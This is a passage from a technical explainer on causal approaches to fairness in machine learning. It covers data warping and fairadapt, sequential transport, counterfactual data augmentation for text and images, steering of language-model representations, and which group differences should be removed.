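P(risk | amount, savings, age, sex) × P(savings | age, sex) × P(amount | age, sex) × P(age) × P(sex)

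If men are the reference group, the FiND world has almost the same factors, except that "sex" becomes "man" in the first three:

P(risk | amount, savings, age, man) × P(savings | age, man) × P(amount | age, man) × P(age) × P(sex)

The population still contains the same number of women, with the same ages. But their savings, the amounts they apply for and their repayment now follow the distributions for men of the same age. If women were the reference group, the factors would contain "woman" instead, and sex would also have no effect.

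### Keeping everyone's rank

These factors describe a population, but the lender also needs a new record for each woman in the data. Bothmann and colleagues assign one by preserving ranks. A woman whose loan amount is at the 70th percentile among women of her age gets the amount at the 70th percentile among men of that age. In symbols, her recorded amount x becomes the amount x̃ for which

P(amount ≤ x̃ | age, man) = P(amount ≤ x | age, woman)

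Savings change in the same way. The outcome comes last because the new amount and savings affect it. Her rank for the outcome is her position among women who share her age and her recorded amount and savings. Her new outcome has the same rank among men who share her age and her new amount and savings:

P(Y ≤ ỹ | new amount, new savings, age, man) = P(Y ≤ y | recorded amount, recorded savings, age, woman)

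Bothmann and colleagues call the resulting distributions of features and outcomes rank-preserving interventional distributions. The graph determines the order of the steps. Neither amount nor savings affects the other, so the lender can start with either. If the graph had an arrow from savings to amount, the lender would have to start with savings, because the new amount would depend on the new savings.

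The borrower in group B whose savings the quantile map raised from 45 to 60 can now receive a new outcome too. Suppose the outcome is the sum repaid, in thousands of dollars. Its mean is 5 + 0.5 × savings in group B and 10 + 0.5 × savings in group A. Outcomes have the same spread around the mean in both groups, and there are no confounders. The borrower repaid 30.5, which is 3 above the mean of 27.5 for people in group B with savings of 45. For people in group A with savings of 60, the mean is 40 and the same rank is also 3 above it, so the borrower's new outcome is 43.

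The outcome has risen by 12.5. Savings account for 7.5 of this, because savings rose by 15 and each extra unit adds 0.5 to the mean outcome. The other 5 is the direct effect of group, which is the difference between the two groups' mean outcomes at any given level of savings. A lender who changed the outcome but left savings at 45 would remove only this direct effect and get an outcome of 35.5.

The split is unique only because savings have the same effect on the outcome in both groups. If the mean in group A were 4 + 0.6 × savings, the new outcome would still be 43, but the direct effect would depend on where we measured it. It would be 3.5 at the old savings and 5 at the new savings, so the effect through savings would be 9 or 7.5 respectively. Kitagawa's decomposition has the same ambiguity. The warped data aren't affected because they contain only the total effect.

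The method also assumes that the data include every common cause of the mediators and the outcome. If job security affects both a borrower's savings and the outcome but is missing from the data, the lender may overestimate how much higher savings alone would improve that outcome.

### The residual algorithm

Ranking a woman among women of exactly her age requires the full distribution of loan amounts at every age, and few data sets are large enough to estimate it. Bothmann and colleagues estimate only the average at each age and rank people by how far they are from it. For loan amounts, the algorithm has five steps:

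1. Fit two models that predict the amount from age, one for women and one for men.
2. Subtract each person's prediction from their recorded amount to get a residual.
3. For each woman, calculate the share of women whose residual is no larger than hers.
4. Find the residual at the same percentile among the men.
5. Add this residual to the men's model's prediction for her age.

The example has no ages, so the model for group B predicts savings of 40 for everyone in the group. The borrower with savings of 45 therefore has a residual of 5, which is at the 84th percentile for group B. In group A, the residual at that percentile is 10 and the model predicts 50, so the borrower's new savings value is 60.

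The two outcome models also use amount and savings. In the last step, the lender puts the woman's new amount and savings into the men's model instead of the recorded ones.

The algorithm compares residuals across all ages, so it assumes that they are equally spread at every age. Suppose half of the women are 30 and half are 60, and that residuals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 500 at age 30 and 1,500 at age 60. A 30-year-old woman who applied for 500 more than predicted is at the 84th percentile for her age. She is only at the 74th percentile among all women, because many 60-year-olds have larger residuals, so the algorithm gives her the residual at the 74th percentile among men.

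The final model trains on the men's recorded data and the women's warped data, without sex as a feature. When a woman applies for a loan, the lender warps her amount and savings using the models and residuals from the training data, then feeds the result into the final model. Men's applications are not warped, so the lender has to know each applicant's sex even though the final model doesn't use it. In the German data, the algorithm turned one 22-year-old woman's application for 1,567 with small savings into one for 2,095 without small savings. Her predicted probability of being a good risk rose from 58% to 79%.

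### Changing the world or changing the person

The FiND world resembles an older idea. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor counterfactually fair if its predictions for a person would have the same distribution had the person belonged to another group. If U stands for the noise terms of a structural causal model, the condition is

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

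for every prediction y and every other group a′. Checking it takes three steps. The modeller infers the person's noise terms from the recorded data, sets the group to a′, and runs the equations forward to obtain the features the person would then have had.

In this counterfactual world, a person's group changes but the causal relations don't, so a woman becomes a man and sex still affects savings. In the FiND world, she is still a woman, but the causal relations change so that sex no longer affects savings. If ranks are preserved, her features may be identical in both worlds. For example, the borrower with real savings of 45 has 60 in both.

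The approaches nevertheless lead to different models. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute doesn't affect. They propose estimating the noise terms, which meet this condition, and training a model to predict the recorded outcome from them. In the example, this model gives the same prediction to everyone who is one standard deviation above their group's mean savings. If the groups are equally large, the prediction is 33.75, the average of the mean outcomes for such people in group B (27.5) and group A (40). A model trained on warped data predicts 40 for all of them, because warping has also changed group B's outcomes. Both models give a borrower and their counterfactual the same prediction, and in this sense *What Is Fairness?* counts the warped model as counterfactually fair. But Kusner and colleagues'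 model keeps half of the historical disadvantage, which lowers its predictions for both groups.

### Fairadapt

Two other methods also change variables along a causal graph, but their inventors describe the results as counterfactuals. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (Plečko and Meinshausen, 2019) sets the protected attribute to the same baseline value for everyone and calculates the features and outcome each person would then have had. Their software is called fairadapt.

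In their loan example, sex affects education and salary, and education also affects salary. With men as the baseline, a woman who is better educated than 60% of women gets the education level of a man who is better educated than 60% of men. She then gets the salary that ranks as high among men with her new education as her recorded salary ranks among women with her recorded education. Bothmann and colleagues use the same calculation, so the two methods would produce identical features and outcomes given continuous variables, the same graph and perfect estimates. Bothmann and colleagues avoid setting anyone's sex to a new value because some philosophers doubt that such an intervention makes sense. Leininger and colleagues consider the difference unimportant in practice, since the modeller can restore everyone's recorded sex after the adaptation.

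The more practical difference is how the methods estimate ranks. Fairadapt uses quantile regression forests. A random forest is made of many decision trees, each of which sorts people with similar features into the same leaf. An ordinary forest predicts the average outcome in the leaves a person reaches, while a quantile regression forest uses the whole distribution of outcomes there. The estimated spread of outcomes can therefore differ between the young and the old, which the residual algorithm doesn't allow. But forests need more data than a simple regression to estimate the tails of a distribution well.

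Plečko and Meinshausen also show adapted records from the Broward County data, with white defendants as the baseline. One non-white man aged 30 had 17 prior offences and no juvenile record, and fairadapt reduced his prior offences to 13. Another non-white man of the same age had 20 prior offences and two juvenile felonies. Fairadapt removed the felonies and reduced his prior offences to 11, fewer than the first man's 13. The graph has an arrow from juvenile offences to later ones, so removing the second man's felonies further reduces his prior offences.

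The modeller can train the final model on the adapted data, or train it on the recorded data with the group as a feature and then apply it to adapted applicants as if they all belonged to the baseline group. In the savings example, both procedures predict 40 for the borrower whose savings rose to 60. Plečko and Meinshausen warn against combining adapted features with recorded outcomes, because the outcomes still contain the group's effect. With no exempted variables, this combination would give the borrower 33.75, the same as the counterfactually fair model.

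No data can show whether people would keep their ranks in another group. Plečko and Meinshausen prove that the guarantee for groups holds even if they don't, so only statements about individuals depend on the ranks. If the lender reversed everyone's rank, savings of 45 would become 40 instead of 60, but group B as a whole would still have the same savings distribution as group A.

### Sequential transport

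Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2025), in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*, arrive at nearly the same procedure from optimal transport. For a single feature, the optimal transport map is the quantile map. They apply one such map to each variable in the order of the graph, and each map depends on the variable's direct causes:

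T(x₁, …, x_d) = (T₁(x₁), T₂(x₂ | causes of x₂), …, T_d(x_d | causes of x_d))

To estimate a map for a particular borrower, Fernandes Machado and colleagues give more weight to people in the borrower's own group whose values for the causes are close to the borrower's recorded values. In the reference group, they give more weight to people whose values are close to the borrower's new ones. They use the new records to test whether an existing model is fair and leave training models on those records to future work.

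If the graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, sequential transport is the same as the older Knothe-Rosenblatt rearrangement, which handles variables one at a time in a fixed order. Ordinary optimal transport moves all features at once, so it needs no order. It corresponds to a graph with arrows in both directions between every pair of features, which standard causal graphs don't allow.

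Reversing one arrow in the causal graph can change a person's adjusted record. Suppose that savings and income are both normally distributed, and that they are uncorrelated in group B but have a correlation of 0.6 in group A. The borrower with savings of 45 has the average income for group B. If income affects savings, the lender adjusts income first, to the average for group A. Among people in group A with average income, savings have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 8. The borrower's savings stay one standard deviation above the mean, so they become 58. If savings affect income instead, the lender adjusts savings first, to 60. Income then becomes 0.6 standard deviations above group A's average, which is the expected income for someone in group A with savings of 60.

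Both versions give group B exactly the same joint distribution as group A, so it is impossible to tell from the data which version is right. In a simulation by Fernandes Machado and colleagues, a model gave one person a score of 18.2%. It gave the person's counterfactual a score of 61.4% when the graph had an arrow from the first feature to the second, and 56.3% when the arrow was reversed.

The direction matters here because the groups differ in how strongly savings and income are correlated. If the correlation were 0.6 in both groups, either direction would give the borrower savings of 60 and an average income. When Fernandes Machado and colleagues added a false arrow between two features that were independent in both groups, the results hardly changed.

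### Variables with only two values

Preserving ranks is harder when many people share the same value. In the original loan example, savings are either high or low, so the low savers who make up the bottom 70% of group B are all tied. Fairadapt breaks the ties at random, as Johndrow and Lum do, so each low saver has a 3/7 chance of becoming a high saver. Unlike Johndrow and Lum, fairadapt then changes the outcomes as well.

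Of every 1,000 borrowers in group B, 700 have low savings, of whom 280 defaulted, and 300 have high savings, of whom 45 defaulted. Fairadapt turns about 300 of the low savers into high savers, including 120 who defaulted. The default rate is 40% among group B's low savers but only 10% among group A's high savers, so 90 of these 120 defaulters become repayers. Among borrowers who remain low savers, the rate falls only from 40% to 30%, so 40 of their 160 defaulters become repayers. Among the original high savers, it falls from 15% to 10%, so 15 of the 45 defaulters become repayers.

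Altogether, 145 people who defaulted now count as having repaid, which raises group B's repayment rate from 67.5% to 82%. Of the group's 600 high savers, 540 (90%) repay, and of its 400 low savers, 280 (70%) repay, the same rates as in group A. When Johndrow and Lum's repair changed only savings, repayment among group B's high savers fell to 72.5%.

Awkwardly, chance decides who benefits. Two applicants with identical records can receive different adapted savings and therefore different decisions. Plečko and Meinshausen consider averaging over the random draws but reject it for yes-or-no decisions. In their example, half of the baseline group has a certain feature, compared with 40% of the other group. To make the groups equal, a sixth of the people in the other group who lack the feature must acquire it. If all of them received the average value of 1/6 instead, they would still be identical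 on this feature, and a classifier would have to accept all of them or none. The method therefore chooses a sixth of them at random.

Bothmann and colleagues avoid random draws. For a variable with values 0 and 1, the residual is the recorded value minus the probability their model predicts. The warped value is a score between −1 and 2. They use the raw score to warp later variables and convert it to 0 or 1 only where the final model needs a definite value.

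This works only if other variables break the ties, and the loan example has no other variables. The model for group B predicts high savings with a probability of 0.3 for everyone, so each low saver has a residual of −0.3, and 70% of the group have a residual no larger than that. In group A, the residual is −0.6 for the bottom 40% and 0.4 for everyone else, so the 70th percentile is 0.4. Adding this to group A's prediction of 0.6 gives 1, so the algorithm, applied literally, turns everyone in group B into a high saver.

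If the models also use age, most people have slightly different residuals and the ties disappear, but age then determines who benefits. Suppose young people are less likely to have high savings. A young low saver then has a residual closer to zero than an old low saver does, so the young one ranks higher and becomes a high saver sooner. In the German data, the four women whose predictions rose most were between 20 and 22, and the algorithm had removed the "small savings" label from all of them.

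Sequential transport uses chance differently. Fernandes Machado and colleagues fit a model to the reference group that predicts the probability of each category from the variable's causes, then draw a category at random using those probabilities. The person's recorded category doesn't affect the draw. A high saver in group B has a 40% chance of becoming a low saver. The earlier structural causal model with two independent random numbers per person gave the same chances.

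| | B's low savers who get high savings | B's high savers who keep them | High savers in B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairadapt | 43% | 100% | 60% |
| Residual algorithm, no other variables | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sequential transport | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Categories without a natural order, such as the purpose of a loan, have no ranks. Fairadapt can order them by the rate of good outcomes in the baseline group. If no order makes sense, it changes as few people's categories as possible, but there may be several equally good ways to do this.

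### Why all three fairness metrics hold

Leininger and colleagues' result that any predictor trained on features from the FiND world satisfies all three fairness metrics there has a short proof. Let X* and Y* be the features and the outcome in the FiND world, where X* includes everything the model uses, even variables such as age that warping leaves alone. Suppose that the group is independent of the features and the outcome jointly:

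P(X*, Y* | A) = P(X*, Y*)

The prediction Ŷ depends only on X*, so the pair of prediction and outcome is also independent of the group:

P(Ŷ, Y* | A) = P(Ŷ, Y*)

The three metrics follow from this equation:

- Adding up over both values of Y* gives P(Ŷ | A) = P(Ŷ), which is demographic parity.
- Dividing by P(Y* | A), which equals P(Y*), gives P(Ŷ | Y*, A) = P(Ŷ | Y*), which is equalised odds.
- Dividing by P(Ŷ | A), which equals P(Ŷ), gives P(Y* | Ŷ, A) = P(Y* | Ŷ), which is predictive parity.

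The word "jointly" is essential. Suppose that A and Y are two fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and that Ŷ = A xor Y, so Ŷ is 1 if A and Y differ and 0 if they are the same. Y and Ŷ are each 1 for half of each group, so A is independent of Y and of Ŷ separately. But the prediction is always right when A = 0 and always wrong when A = 1.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a positive outcome | 50% | 50% |
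| Positive predictions | 50% | 50% |
| True-positive rate | 100% | 0% |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 100% |
| Positive predictions that are correct | 100% | 0% |

The same thing can happen to a lender whose model never uses the group. Suppose half of each group has high savings and half of each group repays, but in group 0 the high savers repay and in group 1 the low savers do. A model that approves high savers produces this table, so equalising the features and the outcome separately is not enough. The warping methods avoid this by choosing each new outcome according to the person's new features, which also makes the relationship between features and outcome the same in both groups.

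Leininger and colleagues derive equalised odds from Ŷ and Y* each being independent of the group, A. This step uses a rule called composition, by which A is independent of two variables jointly if it is independent of each separately. Composition doesn't hold for all probability distributions, as the example with the coins shows. It does hold for independences read off a causal graph, which is how Leininger and colleagues use it. If no arrows connect A to the rest of the graph, A is independent of all the other variables jointly.

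The definition of the FiND world does not guarantee such a graph, since it only requires that the group have no effect on the outcome. Kusner and colleagues describe a car insurer for which this isn't enough. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. Race has no effect on accidents, so the definition requires no change. But an insurer that predicts accidents from the colour of the car will charge people of this race more. To obtain the three metrics, the modeller must warp every feature that the group affects, including features that don't affect the outcome.

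The groups must also have the same distribution of the variables that warping does not change. Suppose that older borrowers repay at 90% and younger ones at 70% in both groups, but 60% of group A and only 30% of group B are older. Repayment is then 82% in group A and 76% in group B, even if group has no effect on anything. Sampling alone can produce such differences. Plečko and Meinshausen found that sex was related to age and race in the American census data, although their causal graph had no arrows between sex and either variable. They attributed this to the way the sample was drawn and discarded part of the data to correct it.

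If these conditions are met, the conflict between fairness metrics disappears, as Kusner and colleagues had already noted. But every predictor, good or bad, then satisfies the metrics. A lender who decided by tossing a coin would satisfy all three in the FiND world. Bothmann and colleagues do not accept these metrics as evidence that warping has worked, because in their view the metrics reflect no clearly defined concept of fairness. After warping the data, they judge a model by how accurately it predicts.

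## How is the idea applied to text, images and language models?

In a lender's records, "the same composition" means the same distribution of columns such as savings and age. Sentences and photographs have no such columns, so the modeller first has to choose which features to use. These can be the words around a gendered word, the labels attached to a photograph, or the numbers that a neural network computes from the text or image.

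### Swapping words

For text, the usual method is counterfactual data augmentation, which Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*. For each training sentence x with label y, they add a copy c(x) in which every gendered word changes places with its partner on a list (he/she, king/queen, actor/actress). The label stays the same:

augmented data = D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D}

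*Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example "the guy programmed at his computer". Swapping only the gendered words produces "the woman programmed at her computer", and both sentences go into the training data.

Suppose a corpus has 100 sentences about doctors, 80 of them with male words and 20 with female words, and 100 about nurses, 10 with male words and 90 with female words. Sentences about doctors make up 89% of those with male words and 18% of those with female words. After augmentation, there are 100 sentences for each combination of occupation and gender, so sentences about doctors make up 50% of both groups. Both groups now have the composition of the whole corpus, so neither serves as the reference group. Each copy keeps its label, so the relationship between text and outcome is also the same for both.

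Reweighting could not achieve this because it requires overlap, and almost every sentence in a corpus is unique. A male sentence rarely has a female version to give more weight to, but swapping creates one.

Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, swap the gendered words in each document with a probability of one half instead of adding a swapped copy. This gives roughly the same balance without doubling the corpus, and it avoids unnatural text in which nearly every word occurs an even number of times.

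### Where swapping fails

Even in English, a list of word pairs is not enough. "Her teacher was proud of her" should become "his teacher was proud of him", so the program has to identify which "her" is possessive. Other languages are harder because changing a noun's gender can also change the words around it. In Spanish, "el ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled) becomes "la ingeniera alemana es muy experta", with four changed words. In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019) change the gender of one noun and use a probabilistic model of the sentence's grammatical structure to find which other words must agree with it. They got about 90% of the other word forms right in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. But in "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and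 writer), their program may change only one of the two nouns, because it can't detect that both refer to the same man.

Lu and colleagues leave gendered words unchanged if they refer to a named person, so that Queen Elizabeth does not become a king. Hall Maudslay and colleagues object that this can strengthen a stereotype. If a text calls Tom a powerful executive and refers to him as "he", the copy added to the corpus is identical, so the corpus now links "he" with "executive" twice. They therefore also swap first names, using 2,500 pairs matched by how common each name is and how strongly it is associated with one sex.

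Swapping gendered words makes some sentences false or absurd. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) cites "he has hot flashes because of menopause". Words like "uterus" have no counterpart, and the pair manager/manageress perpetuates the idea that a manager is a man. Historical statements can also become false. "Swiss women gained the vote in federal elections in 1971" is true, but the same sentence about Swiss men is not, and the exception for named people doesn't cover it. Such errors matter little if the task is to work out whom a pronoun refers to, but a language model learns to predict the text itself, so it would learn a history in which the discrimination never happened.

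### What the experiments measured

Lu and colleagues first tested coreference resolution, the task of deciding which words refer to the same person. In sentences like "The doctor ran because he is late", they compared how strongly a model linked the occupation to "he" and to "she". Augmentation reduced the average difference across occupations by 66% in one model and 68% in another, while accuracy changed by 0.2 points or less. In a small language model, they compared the probability of each occupation after "He is a" and "She is a". The difference fell by 46% when they exempted named people from the swaps and by 85% when they swapped everything. This second measure uses the same word pairs as the swaps, so it partly tests whether the model learned the swaps it was trained on.

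Hall Maudslay and colleagues looked for associations that the swaps don't directly address in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the contexts it occurs in. The embeddings of "football" and "business", for example, may end up close together because both words often occur near male words. After the researchers swapped words and names in Wikipedia, a classifier could still tell from the embeddings whether a word had originally leaned male or female in 88.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. They note that not all of this is necessarily bias, since "engineer" and "car" may be related for reasons that have little to do with gender.

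Augmentation can reduce a gap between groups partly by making predictions worse for the better-served group. In an experiment in *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), adding pronoun-swapped copies cut a classifier's accuracy gap between male and female examples from 7.2 percentage points to 0.7. Accuracy rose from 91.3% to 95.6% for female examples but fell from 98.6% to 96.3% for male ones.

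Swapping gendered words can also damage a language model. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, compared plain swaps with swaps that a larger language model had rewritten to add context. They discarded the 30% of rewritten sentences whose meaning the smaller model was most uncertain about. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a stereotypical continuation to an anti-stereotypical one, so 50 is neutral. The language score is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful continuation to a meaningless one.

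| | BERT: stereotype | BERT: language | GPT-2: stereotype | GPT-2: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.0 | 79.9 | 63.2 | 77.5 |
| Plain swaps | 58.6 | 68.4 | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| Rewritten swaps | 57.8 | 78.7 | 56.1 | 75.3 |

Plain swapping lowered BERT's language ability score by 11.5 points and improved its stereotype score by less than 1.5 points. Rewriting avoids most of the loss in language ability, but most of the stereotypes remain. BERT and GPT-2 are very old models. Parihar and colleagues report similar patterns for Llama-3.2-1B, which is newer but still small.

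Researchers need access to a model's training data to trace its behaviour to them, so they use open models rather than the strongest ones. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) examined early checkpoints of two OLMo 2 models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They found occupations for which a model resolved pronouns correctly only when the gender fitted the stereotype. They then returned to the previous checkpoint and collected the documents mentioning those occupations that the model had trained on between the two checkpoints. They changed every stereotypical pronoun in these documents to the opposite gender and repeated that stretch of training. The bias fell in both models, for both male and female stereotypes, although these edits reverse the stereotype instead of balancing the text.

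A modeller can't infer a language model's behaviour from the gender balance of one stage's training data. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) prompted successive versions of OLMo 3 7B to write stories about workers without specifying the workers' gender. The first stage of fine-tuning more than doubled the odds that the worker was a woman, and by the last stage the odds were 3.1 times those of the original model. Yet the data for the first stage contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and its mentions of the 15 occupations studied were mostly male. Stereotypes also persisted, with secretaries still far more likely than carpenters to be women. The study didn't test augmentation, since nobody had swapped any words in the training data.

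### Balanced and edited images

The simplest way to balance a set of photographs is to select or weight them so that each label, such as "cooking", occurs equally often with men and women. Photographs of men cooking may still differ from those of women cooking in clothing, surroundings and much else that nobody has labelled.

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) measured how much a dataset's labels, and the predictions of a model trained on it, reveal about gender. Models amplified the gender associations in their training data, and balancing the data did not make their predictions unbiased. Training a network to remove gender information from its internal representations worked better than blurring or masking people in the images.

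A modeller can also generate the missing images, much as word swapping is used to produce the missing sentences. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) used InstructPix2Pix, which edits images from written instructions, to change the apparent sex of people in two collections of face photographs, CelebA and LFW. Five people checked each edited test image against features such as facial hair, jawline and hairline. Only 230 of 720 pairs from CelebA and 144 of 632 from LFW passed. The checkers had to accept changes in makeup, because the editing model tended to remove it when making a woman look like a man.

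The classifiers had to recognise blond hair in CelebA and smiling in LFW. Jung and colleagues measured counterfactual fairness by how often a prediction changed between a photograph and its edited version. For group fairness, they used equalised odds and reported the largest gap, on the original test photographs, between men and women with the same true label.

| Training method | CelebA: changed predictions | CelebA: gap | LFW: changed predictions | LFW: gap |
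|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.3% | 47.1 points | 18.1% | 7.7 points |
| Edited copies added | 4.7% | 44.7 points | 12.2% | 7.9 points |
| Penalty for treating a pair differently | 2.5% | 51.0 points | 9.2% | 8.7 points |
| Kamiran and Calders weights | 5.5% | 24.2 points | 18.7% | 6.9 points |
| Distillation | 4.4% | 13.2 points | 7.9% | 1.9 points |

The penalty made predictions much more consistent within pairs but widened the gap between the groups. The old weights, which require no edited images, roughly halved both figures on CelebA but had little effect on LFW. The counterfactual results rest on few images, since 10.3% of 230 pairs is about 24. The edited training images were also unfiltered, and most would have failed the human check if they were no better than the test images.

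Jung and colleagues attribute the widening to features that are correlated with sex but not changed by the edit, such as hair length. A classifier that learns to ignore beards and jawlines can rely more heavily on hair length. When they edited only the hair length in CelebA photographs, 15.3% of predictions changed under ordinary training and 20.4% under the penalty. They also prove that, for a counterfactually fair classifier, the gap has an upper bound that increases with the classifier's sensitivity to such a feature.

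Their remedy is distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. For each pair of images, they average an ordinary model's internal representations of the two and train a new model to produce that average for both. On CelebA, changing hair length then altered only 10.9% of the new model's predictions, and accuracy fell from 95.5% to 93.1%.

Hair length is like a variable that warping leaves unchanged even though its distribution differs between the groups. Whether it should change depends on the causal graph. Jung and colleagues define sex by visible characteristics such as a beard, which does not cause short hair, so hair length should stay the same. If sex instead includes how society expects men and women to look, hair length is a mediator, and a correct counterfactual photograph would change it too.

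### Steering a model's internal representations

A modeller can also leave the text unchanged and alter the numbers that a language model computes from it. Sharma and colleagues did this with Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies labelled by profession and gender. A classifier predicts each person's profession from the representation of their biography produced by Llama-2 7B, an open language model. They measured fairness by the gap in true-positive rates between men and women, for example how much more often the classifier correctly identifies male surgeons than female surgeons.

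The method first estimates the means and covariances of the representations, where a covariance describes how two of the numbers in a representation vary together. It then computes the means and covariances of a nearby ideal distribution, on which the best classifier would be exactly fair, changing only the disadvantaged group's distribution. Finally, it moves the representations towards the ideal distribution with an affine transformation, which multiplies each representation by a matrix and adds a constant vector.

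An earlier method, MiMiC, matches the groups' means and covariances, which is the closest equivalent here to giving the groups the same composition. An ideal distribution requires less, because the groups may still lie in different places.

Steering reduced the gap for every profession, often at least as much as MiMiC or LEACE, a method that erases information about a concept such as gender. Accuracy was between 77% and 79% for all the methods, so reducing the gaps had little effect on it. But the gaps did not disappear. The theoretical guarantee of exact fairness assumes that the representations follow normal distributions and that each profession is equally common among men and women, and real biographies are unlikely to satisfy either assumption.

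The steered representation may not correspond to any biography a person could write. A reader can see when swapping words has made a sentence absurd, but cannot check the representation this way because it is a list of several thousand numbers.

### What a swap shows about causes

If an analyst changes one word in the input, runs the same model again and gets a different output, the change caused the difference. Confounding is impossible because the analyst chose the word and kept everything else fixed. If the model's output varies randomly between runs, the analyst has to compare averages over many runs. Lu and colleagues call this method "causal testing", and it supports claims about how the model responds to its input.

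A counterfactual comparison supports claims only about what the analyst changed. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that assess emergency patients, swaps both the stated gender and the first name in its main test, so a difference in the assessments could come from the name alone. Separate tests change only the gender, turning "Keisha, 59-year-old female" into "Keisha, 59-year-old male", or only the name, replacing Keisha with Aaliyah. The audit makes no pairs from 22 cases involving conditions such as pregnancy or prostate complaints, where a gender swap would be medically implausible. Edits to a face are harder to test separately, because the jawline, skin and makeup may all change at once.

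Nadkarni and colleagues' experiment supports a different causal claim, about the effect of training data on a model. They started each training run from the same checkpoint, kept the documents in the same order and changed only the pronouns. Because identical runs still gave slightly different results, they repeated each run three times. They do not claim that pronouns are the only cause of the bias.

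Neither kind of experiment shows what would have happened to a person of another sex. If a biography reads "She returned to nursing after three years at home with her children", the swapped version describes a man who also became a nurse and spent three years at home. Finding the counterfactual that Kusner and colleagues define would require working out whether he would have done either. Swapping the pronouns is like changing a borrower's recorded group but leaving savings at 45, when the causal model predicts they would have been 60. A model that scores both biographies identically is not responding to the pronouns, but it may still give a lower score for the three years at home, which more women than men have on their record.

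## Which group differences should be removed, and which may stay?

Data about careers cannot settle whether a model may give a lower score to someone who spent three years at home with children. By removing this effect from its training data or leaving it in, an employer decides whether such breaks may put women at a disadvantage. A causal graph shows which variables the protected attribute affects, but not which of those effects are unjust. Bothmann and colleagues therefore leave it to people to decide which attributes are protected and how treatment should depend on the remaining differences.

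In a well-known example from 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44.3% of the men who applied to its graduate school but only 34.6% of the women. Women had applied more often to departments with low acceptance rates, and a department-by-department comparison showed a slight advantage for women. In *Interventional Fairness*, Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) treat the choice of department as a legitimate influence on admission, so they see no evidence of discrimination in these figures.

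Suppose one department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 20%, regardless of sex. If 70% of men and 30% of women apply to the first department, and the rest apply to the second, the university admits 48% of men and 32% of women. If choice of department is a legitimate reason for this difference, there is nothing to remove. If it isn't, the modeller gives women the same distribution of departments as men, which raises their admission rate to 48%. Both cases use the same data and the same causal graph, in which sex affects department and department affects admission.

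Someone who prefers the second version might argue that schools steered girls away from certain subjects, or that the university offers too few places in the subjects women choose. Historians could investigate both claims, but even if both are true, somebody still has to decide whether the admissions office should make up for the disadvantage.

### Removing every effect

Bothmann and colleagues would remove the effect through department too, because their FiND world has no indirect effects. In their view, if the law treats two people who differ only in ethnicity as equal, the later consequences of ethnicity must not make them unequal. In their example of a court predicting reoffending, ethnicity may affect where people live and how much schooling they get, and both may affect reoffending. Society can take responsibility for these consequences instead of leaving the defendant to bear them.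 They accept that future laws may call for removing only some of the effects.

Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, also appeal to the law but reach a different conclusion. They quote a 1996 ruling in which an American appeals court said the question is whether the employer would have acted in the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". Keeping everything else the same leaves only the direct effect of race or sex, so under this test an employer may use qualifications that differ between the sexes. The doctrine of disparate impact is stricter because results also matter. The legal argument for removing every effect therefore depends on which law applies.

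Removing every effect can also override what people want or need. In the German credit data, warping increased the amount that one young woman had applied for. If women apply for smaller loans because they prefer to owe less, the lender would be assessing her for a larger loan than she wanted. A model that predicts who needs breast cancer screening would be useless if it were trained on data from a world where sex has no effect on breast cancer.

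The framework of Bothmann and colleagues can handle differences in need, because people decide separately for each task which attributes to protect, and nobody has to protect sex when planning cancer screening. Differences in preference are harder to handle, because women might ask for smaller loans if they expect the bank to refuse larger ones, and the preference would then result from unequal treatment. Bothmann and colleagues point out that events in a person's life rarely have a single cause, so society has to negotiate who is responsible for what. A lender who takes the preference at face value would have to keep the causal arrow from sex to loan amount, and so remove only some of the effects of sex.

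Sandra Wachter and colleagues (2021) make a related distinction between fairness measures. A measure is bias-preserving if a model that reproduced every recorded outcome would always satisfy it, and bias-transforming if such a model could fail it. In the loan example, a perfect model would approve 82% of group A and 67.5% of group B. It would satisfy equalised odds, because it makes no errors, but fail demographic parity, because the approval rates differ. Wachter and colleagues link bias-preserving measures to formal equality in European law, and bias-transforming measures to substantive equality, which calls for action against historical inequalities. Bothmann and colleagues associate the FiND world with substantive equality. Even equalised odds no longer preserves the recorded gap if the lender computes it from warped outcomes, because warping has already removed the gap.

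### A fair world that keeps some effects

Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as a path-specific effect, the part of a causal effect that runs along chosen arrows of the causal graph. Which arrows count as unfair depends on the job. In their example, a construction agency may use a strength test even though men and women score differently on it, but an accounting firm may not. Sex must not affect the agency's hiring directly or through the number of children an applicant has.

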